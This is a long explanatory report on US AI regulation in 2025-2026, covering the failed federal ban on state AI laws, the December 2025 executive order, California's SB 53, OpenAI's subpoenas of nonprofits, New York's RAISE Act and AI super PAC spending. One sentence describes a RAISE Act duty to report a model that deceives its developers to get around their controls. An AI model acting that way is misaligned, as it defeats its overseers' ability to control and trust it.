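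Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, cited an EU-funded estimate that complying with the European AI Act would cost a company more than $200,000 at first and nearly $80,000 a year afterward. A young start-up has about $50,000 a month to spend, so the initial cost alone would use up four months of its budget. But the estimate is mainly for setting up a quality management system from scratch, which the Act requires only of companies with high-risk products. Engine also gave a more relevant estimate, that each new or amended U.S. state privacy law costs a start-up $15,000 to $60,000, or roughly one to five weeks of the same budget.

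That is a real cost, but it comes from laws on how businesses use data and software. The founders who signed the letter ran companies such as Pills2Me in Las Vegas and Websites4Everyone in Ohio. Laws on frontier models would not have applied to them, because their companies don't train such models. The patchwork argument is much stronger against fifty laws on AI in hiring than against a few laws on catastrophic risk, but the ban treated both alike.

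Many supporters also wanted a national framework, which the ban did not contain. Business groups in Arizona asked Congress for a "clear and consistent national framework" and noted that Arizona had done little to regulate AI. Their letter and one from Colorado business groups end with the same sentence about standing ready to collaborate, so both groups probably used a template, as campaigners on every side often do. Large companies made the same case in person. Sam Altman, who had recommended licenses for powerful AI two years earlier, told legislators that he favored "light-touch" rules, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also urged Congress to deal with conflicting state laws.

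The other main argument for a ban was competition with China. Sacks later said that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise "to basically beat us in AI". This argument supports a ban only if state laws slow American developers more than Chinese law slows Chinese developers. China requires companies to register public chatbots with the government before release, which is stricter than anything California had passed.

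### How 99 senators came to vote against it

More than 140 organizations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and a union of Google workers, asked the House to drop the ban. They wrote that under it, a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and still be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". This was an exaggeration, since ordinary fraud and negligence laws would mostly have survived. They also pointed out, more convincingly, that Congress had failed to pass broad AI protections of its own, so the ban would have removed the only AI-specific rules many Americans had.

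Republicans did more to defeat the ban, because their party controlled both chambers. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the opponents. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene warned that she would vote against the whole bill if the Senate kept the ban, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025). The House had passed the bill by one vote, so Republican leaders had to take her warning seriously.

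Republicans also had to fit the ban into a Senate budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes measures that aren't mainly about the budget. So Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband networks. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the condition as applying to additional money, but the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said it held all $42 billion of the broadband program hostage. Either way, senators from rural states now had to weigh AI policy against internet connections for their constituents.

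Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that Cruz's first version of the ban would undermine laws on children's safety and privacy. The two then agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cantwell said the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers" and called it "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it early on July 1.

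The 99-1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Cruz himself voted to delete it once he had lost, and the only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed Trump's wider bill. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reported that Cruz blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", without mentioning the Republican governors and attorneys general who had also objected. Nobody knows how many senators would have accepted a five-year ban if Blackburn had kept to the deal. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee behind the ban, promised to keep working for preemption.

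### The executive order of December 2025

After House leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill that autumn, Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. His December 11 order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It repeats the patchwork argument, adding that the burden falls particularly on start-ups, and says that some states regulate beyond their borders.

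The order's main example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it claims "may even force AI models to produce false results". The claim has some merit. If a lender's model predicts defaults accurately but rejects one ethnic group more often, the lender may have to change its scores to comply, and the new scores may be less accurate. But the lender could instead keep the scores and change the decisions it bases on them. The example also has little to do with safety laws like California's, which require companies to publish information and don't dictate a model's answers.

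An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out within days of Trump's order. The order therefore relied on lawsuits, grant money and agency statements. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describe the progress of each approach.

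| Instruction in the order | Result |
|---|---|
| The attorney general must form a task force to sue states | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled |
| The Commerce Department must deny leftover broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | No sign by June 2026 that it had withheld any |
| The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | A draft statement in July 2026, nearly four months after the deadline |
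| White House advisers must recommend a preemption law to Congress | A framework in March 2026, but no law by late November |

Under the order, the advisers could not recommend preempting state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure or the government's own use of AI. Those exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. The White House did say it would not target state laws that protected children and consumers.

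The order's disclosure provisions matter most for safety laws. They direct the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state ones. Either provision could be used against a transparency law, although companies in many industries already have to publish safety information.

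### What the states did next

Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before. Legislators had introduced more bills than in the previous year, Justine Gluck told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News. Gluck, who works at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry and academia, said the sponsors included Republicans. These bills tended to be narrower than earlier ones, dealing with how chatbots treat children or how employers use AI. In Illinois, legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models write plans for preventing catastrophes and hire independent auditors to check that they followed them. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said of Illinois, "we're pretty independent." Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier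 AI* (2026).

In Colorado, by contrast, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law in May 2026. The new law relies mostly on notifying people, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original. (The Associated Press seems to have overlooked the Justice Department's case when it wrote in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law.) The lawsuits may have sped up the replacement, but Polis had expressed doubts about the 2024 law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once.

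Later proposals in Congress offered a federal rule in exchange for limiting the states, which the 2025 ban had not done. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Members of both parties criticized it harshly. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from adding new duties for developers in just three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the same areas that state safety laws cover. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, called for changing it to let stricter state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reported. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so a version like that has a better chance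 than the 2025 ban had.

### SB 53, the law California did pass

California had meanwhile passed the sort of law the ban would have blocked. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) summarizes the law as requiring developers to publish a safety framework, report on each model when they release or substantially change it, tell the state about critical safety incidents and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law also protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

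A large developer can choose its own precautions, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, dropped most of what had made SB 1047 controversial.

| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
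| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, rising to 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

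The penalty is small for the companies it is meant to influence. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose at most 0.2 percent of it for one violation, and the biggest developers would barely notice. Companies would probably worry more about bad publicity or a whistleblower's evidence in a later lawsuit.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied them. An earlier version required outside audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million, but legislators removed both provisions shortly before the final vote. Lobbying explains only part of the difference from SB 1047. Wiener's new bill initially contained little more than whistleblower protection and a plan for public computing power. He added the transparency rules in July, after Newsom's expert group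 had recommended more disclosure.

Trade groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53. Anthropic was the only major developer to back it, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a step in the right direction, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company was "pleased", according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill.

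While SB 53 was still under negotiation, OpenAI asked Newsom's office to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. This was its main suggestion, and it would have changed the bill a great deal. OpenAI had already done both, so it could have complied without doing anything new. Its argument about duplication was reasonable up to a point, because a company that has written one good safety plan gains little by writing another. But under the European code developers send their full plans to regulators, while SB 53 makes them publish theirs, and federal testing agreements were voluntary. The final law makes a much smaller concession. It lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own rules on incident reports if that standard is at least about as strict.

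### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin, who had criticized Newsom's veto of SB 1047 the year before, was now general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had sponsored SB 1047 and worked on SB 53. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode.

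The subpoenas came out of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional business. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, xAI. Encode was not a party to the suit, but it had filed an amicus brief, an outsider's argument to the court, that supported some of Musk's points.

Calvin described the subpoena on X in October, after Newsom had signed SB 53. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the nine requests in response so that people could judge them. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, a blogger hostile to the company's policy work, transcribes them. Most concerned Musk, such as any part he had played in founding or funding Encode. Two of them also named Meta and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. But OpenAI also asked for the identity of every Encode funder and everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance. The seventh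 request was for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any that involved Musk.

Kwon said that Encode had joined Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding, which raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. Kwon called the subpoena a routine step and said that lawyers normally begin by requesting "all" documents and then negotiate. He said the law firm's usual delivery service had used the deputy and had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards".

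Calvin had written in his original posts that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He believed OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics". Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, called any suggestion of ties to Musk or Meta "false and a distraction", according to The Decoder. Encode did have one indirect connection to Musk. It had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which he advises, according to a news report carried by MEXC. That gave OpenAI some reason to ask about Musk, though a grant from an organization doesn't give its advisers control over the recipient.

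Other nonprofits received similar demands. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, wrote that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded the group. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October report in The Verge, counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas, including the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

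Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out two problems with Kwon's account. Encode's court brief had already disclosed who funded it. Three of the other groups, including the Midas Project, had not filed a brief in Musk's case, but like Encode, they had all campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Page had worked with several of the groups and so was not neutral, but anyone can check both points against the court record. Kwon answered that these groups had "joined in and ran campaigns" backing Musk's opposition. By that reasoning, OpenAI could have demanded the files of almost anyone who disliked the restructuring.

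The request about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. Questions about Musk's money were fair in a lawsuit against him, but this request covered a nonprofit's private messages about a pending bill, even if Musk had nothing to do with them. Some of those messages may have been with OpenAI employees, and the bill was partly meant to protect employees who speak up. Kwon was right that lawyers often start with broad demands and narrow them later, but even a broad first request means a three-person group has to hire a lawyer and lose weeks of work.

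None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten supporters of the bill. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that the company might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he didn't think that would be much better. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Goldman reported that OpenAI never replied. If the company had badly needed the messages about SB 53 for its case against Musk, it would presumably have asked the judge to help it get them.

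Criticism also came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great". He took no position on SB 53 and praised Calvin for speaking up. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with information that was already public. He wrote that the company should not do things "that make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam did not say that anyone had threatened him, and Kwon said OpenAI told its staff they were free to disagree with the company about regulation.

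### Sacks accuses Anthropic

A few days after Calvin's posts, the White House attacked Anthropic, the one large developer that had supported SB 53. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, had published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

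His colleague Sriram Krishnan joined in, accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Legislators had debated the bill in public for months, which makes "sneak" an odd word for it. But Krishnan was right that California's rules would have effects elsewhere, because people outside the state can also read the safety frameworks that developers publish to comply with them.

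Clark replied mildly that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on "the importance for a federal standard", and that the company would love to work with the administration. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it. He said the same of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and contrasted them with unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", a charge unrelated to whether Anthropic was seeking to capture regulators.

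On October 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement about "inaccurate claims" regarding its policies. He took a conciliatory tone, agreeing with Vice President JD Vance that society should maximize helpful uses of AI and minimize harmful ones. Amodei had reasons to be careful. He had earlier compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", and his company sold its Claude models to federal agencies. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. In his view, the company had cast itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

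### Does the capture charge fit SB 53?

SB 53 would do little to help a company burden smaller rivals. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, and Anthropic was already taking in billions. Amodei said Anthropic had supported the exemption for smaller companies and had proposed an early version of it. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

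A start-up with little revenue could still be covered if it trained a frontier model. It would have to publish a short report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents. A company that could raise enough money to train such a model could afford the report, since the required 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours on an H100 chip, or roughly $140 million to $210 million at $2 to $3 an hour.

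Sacks could have made a better argument that SB 53 favored Anthropic over its large rivals. Anthropic had published a safety policy since 2023, so the law cost it little, while a competitor with weaker practices might have to spend more to catch up. But this advantage would probably be small, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published safety frameworks before the law passed. Sacks could also have warned that legislators might later lower the revenue threshold, though they would have to pass another bill to do it.

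Sacks's claim about a "state regulatory frenzy" covered much more than SB 53. Most of the hundreds of state bills that year concerned matters such as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots for children. Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic had caused states to adopt AI protections, though it noted that the company spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the first. Anthropic did help keep state laws possible by lobbying against the ten-year ban, which 17 Republican governors also opposed. Gizmodo also questioned Sacks's own interests, pointing out that his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, had led a $22 million investment that July in a start-up making AI tools for federal contractors.

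OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 was arguably closer to what Sacks described. A developer that already had a federal safety agreement would have automatically met California's requirements, while a large newcomer without one would have had to follow the state's rules or sign up to Europe's.

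## New York's RAISE Act and the election spending that followed

On June 12, 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which was stricter than SB 53 and would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. In December Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only if legislators replaced most of it with text based on SB 53. By then a super PAC with money from AI investors and executives had chosen Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target.

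### What the legislature passed

The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The term also covered some smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

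Before releasing a frontier model, the developer had to write a safety plan, publish it with secrets removed, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to adopt "appropriate safeguards". It could not release the model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

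The bill had no shutdown requirement, yearly audit or perjury clause, so it avoided several of the complaints about SB 1047. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* called it primarily a transparency bill, which was true of most of its clauses, but the ban on release went further. If a company's tests had shown that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, and no safeguard worked, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release before anyone was hurt.

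Bores, who has a master's degree in machine learning, told Transformer that AI companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He said he had sent the companies early drafts of the bill and that some had replied with "very substantive engagement". Venture capital groups in California, he said, had declined to suggest edits and then paid to kill the bill. He compared their methods to those of tobacco and oil companies and accused them of trying to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money".

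### The campaign against the bill

Trade groups had opposed the bill before it passed. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Engine and several others signed the R Street Institute's May 2025 letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They preferred industry best practices, more safety research and enforcement of existing laws against misuse. But existing laws mostly take effect after someone has misused a model, and the bill was meant to prevent disasters that lawsuits could not repair.

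The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than any other group Transformer examined. It signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, one of which provided for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Google showed its ads on the act more than six million times. In an ad on X, the network warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". In November the network and NetChoice were pressing Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

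The AI Alliance, a group led by IBM and Meta, began running ads on November 23 under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth." The ads claimed that the act "would slow down the New York technology ecosystem powering 400,000 high-tech jobs." The Verge first reported the story a month later. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that the Alliance had probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000, and that the ads may have reached more than two million people.

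The AI Alliance took the figure of 400,000 from the state's economic development agency, which was counting all high-tech jobs. On its own campaign page, the Alliance put the number of AI and "AI-adjacent" jobs in New York City at just over 40,000, and the bill applied only to companies that had spent $100 million training frontier models. The ad did not strictly say that anyone would lose a job, but it gave no estimate of the slowdown, so readers could not use the 400,000 figure to judge the bill's effects.

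The campaign page made a more detailed case, but some of it was wrong. It said the bill would regulate any developer that spent more than $5 million on a distilled model. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have had no duties, because it would not have reached the $100 million total. The page also said the bill had no exception for research or internal use. The bill did cover internal use of a finished model, but its definition of deployment excluded training, development and testing.

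The Alliance had a stronger case about open models, which developers cannot control after release, because the bill left courts to decide which risks were unreasonable. It exaggerated when it said developers would be liable for acts they could not predict, since the bill covered harm by other people only if it was a foreseeable and preventable result of the developer's actions. Even so, a cautious developer might have withheld an open model whose risks were merely uncertain. That would have hurt customers, because most of the city's AI start-ups build applications, often on models that other companies have trained.

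Another complaint on the page was that the act would not cover foreign developers. The bill made no exception for them and applied to any frontier model available in New York. It did not cover models that were cheap to train, wherever they came from, and in 2025 some of the best of those were Chinese.

### How universities came to be members

Field's report drew attention mainly because the Alliance's members included New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and other universities. Many had joined long before the bill existed. IBM and Meta launched the group in December 2023 and presented it as a way for researchers and companies to share tools and knowledge. *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (Lucariello, 2023) listed Cornell, Dartmouth, New York University and Yale among the first participants. Louisiana State University joined later by invitation,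 according to Baton Rouge Business Report's *The elite AI Alliance has a new member*.

In June 2025, eight days after the RAISE Act passed, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had split into two organizations, one for research and education and the other for advocacy. Representatives of IBM and Meta would co-chair both. According to the AI Alliance help page, joining the research body is free, but members are expected to contribute time, talent or other resources to its projects. Companies that join the advocacy body pay between $1,250 and $75,000 a year.

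This division should have kept the universities out of the lobbying. The AI Alliance says on its website that its advocacy body sent legislators the Alliance's letter against the bill. But the campaign page said the appeal came from the research body, with its "academic and non-profit institutions", so the universities' names gave the campaign some of its authority.

Nothing suggests that the universities approved or paid for the ads. Field asked them whether they knew about the campaign, and none gave a substantive answer before publication. The universities had little reason to object to the bill, because it exempted their academic research. On its page, the campaign even criticized that exemption, arguing that a university's models might be dangerous too.

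### Hochul's rewrite

In New York a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes to it. On December 9 Hochul sent the sponsors a proposal that replaced the bill's entire text with language close to SB 53, Dayen reported in The American Prospect. The proposal would have dropped the ban on release, allowed 15 days to report most incidents and capped penalties at $1 million.

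In ten days of negotiation, the sponsors won back part of what they had lost. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they restored the 72-hour deadline, required more detail in safety plans and obtained a new state office to oversee the law. Hochul signed the bill on December 19. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

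| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Must describe in detail how the developer handles the risk |
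| Test results | Keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Incidents to report | Any listed event that shows an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused death, injury or very large losses |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Use inside the company | Same rules as release | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
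| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office that can write rules |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The narrower definition of an incident may matter as much as the loss of the ban. If thieves copied the weights of a model that can help design a weapon, the June text would have required the developer to tell the state within three days. The amended law requires the developer to report the theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Developers must also report if, outside a test, a model deceives them to get around their controls and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. San Francisco Public Press omitted this exception when it wrote that companies would now report only after deaths, injuries or billion-dollar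 losses.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because the attorney general can seek penalties only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Transformer had pointed out that the June bill would probably cover Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded company with no revenue. Under the amended law, such a company must still report incidents and publish a short description of any frontier model it releases, but the attorney general can't seek penalties if it fails to do so. City & State New York noted that a revenue test could also miss Chinese developers, which tend to earn less. The industry's preferred threshold probably worsened the problem of foreign competition that the Alliance had complained about.

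New York's law is still stronger than SB 53 in some respects. Large developers must register with the new office, name their main owners and pay the office's running costs, and the office may add reporting requirements. The office cannot refuse to register a company because a model looks dangerous. Field reported that Hochul had lengthened the deadline for reporting incidents, but only her opening proposal did so.

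Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). There was also a sensible case for matching California, because a developer can meet two similar laws with one safety plan, which should be welcome to companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws.

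The rewrite also gave industry much of what it had asked for. A representative of the trade group Tech:NYC had said it wanted the act to resemble California's law. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and supporters of the bill had held one too. Dayen's unnamed sources suggested that Hochul had delayed a decision to raise as much money as possible from both sides, an accusation that is hard to check. The donations show that industry had access to Hochul, but she might have preferred California's text even without them. The Alliance's ads probably made little difference, since they were cheap and began only 16 days before the governor's proposal.

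Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

### Leading the Future chooses a target

Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans fund, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its other backers include Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Newsio (2025) reported that the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as well as the people who supported those policies. The group wants light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. It runs two super PACs to work in both parties, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

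Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, in October 2025. In November Leading the Future named him as its first target. He was an obvious choice, because he had written a bill stricter than SB 53 and Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it. Bores later said that powerful people had "wanted to make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an ally that campaigns against large technology companies, applauded Bores for being chosen and said the attack would strengthen his reputation on AI safety.

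Think Big's first advertisement against him, in December, was about his AI bill. It said the bill "hands AI to state regulators" and would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe". The first claim was misleading because no official would have approved or designed models, although the attorney general could have sued to block a dangerous release. The claim about jobs was a prediction without published evidence.

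Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs only occasionally mentioned their industries in their ads for the Illinois primaries of March 2026. Most of the messages promised to fight President Trump and support liberal policies. Political groups generally use whatever message they think will work, so this choice suggests that the super PACs did not expect a promise of lighter AI regulation to persuade Democratic voters.

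Bores lost the primary on June 23, 2026, to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 39.1 percent to 35.0 percent in the count given by AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The two sides' spending depends on who is counting:

| Count | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Stan, November 2026 | More than $8.1 million by Leading the Future | About $15 million by Public First |
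| AInauten | $8.15 million by Leading the Future | $19.26 million by super PACs with ties to Anthropic |

The first row comes from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The second row probably includes spending by allied groups outside Public First, such as one that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI helped fund. By either count, Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, or more.

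The result is therefore poor evidence that industry money can defeat a safety advocate. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and the lawyer George Conway also ran. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued the day before the vote that the attacks had backfired, and Bores gained support after they began. Yet he lost by about four points, and $8 million of hostile advertising could easily have turned some voters against him. The safety side also failed to get the result it had paid for. Adam Kovacevich, founder of Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

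### The money on both sides

By November 6, super PACs that favored light regulation had spent $27.9 million on the 2026 congressional races. Those that favored safety rules or attacked the industry's power had spent $44.4 million, about 60 percent more. Gage takes these totals from a tracker that Transformer compiles from federal filings. At least a third of the safety side's total went to the Bores primary. Stan reports a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, based on a separate tracker by the writer Molly White.

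Anthropic supplied much of the safety side's money. In February, it announced the first $20 million of its $40 million for Public First Action. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposed to more AI regulation. Dario Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers also gave to the Public First network's super PACs. Like Leading the Future, Public First runs one super PAC for each party, and it can fund them through its nonprofit. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that by mid-2026, one that had backed Bores had received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in a single reporting period.

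Anthropic had reason to expect an attack from Leading the Future's donors, but its donations make it harder to describe the safety camp as a popular movement facing corporate money. The company would have to obey the laws it was promoting, and it was competing with OpenAI, whose president was funding the other side. White told WYSU that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two developers. Safety advocates can reply that a company may support a good law for selfish reasons, as several did with Nvidia's chip bill.

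Leading the Future raised more than the safety side but spent less on candidates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. They ended the campaign with just over $20 million. The $27.9 million the tracker recorded explains only part of the difference. The rest could include pledges, overheads and advertising that did not name a candidate.

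Sledge (2026) examined federal records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions. Reports also differ on spending in individual races. Gage found $3.2 million in federal records for the network's candidate in South Carolina's Senate race, whereas news reports gave $4.8 million. The trackers' totals are best read as minimums.

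### The November results

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that such records mean little because industry super PACs give small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway.

The general election was a harder test.

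| Network | Where it won | Where it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Safe seats, and Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida | Republicans in competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina |
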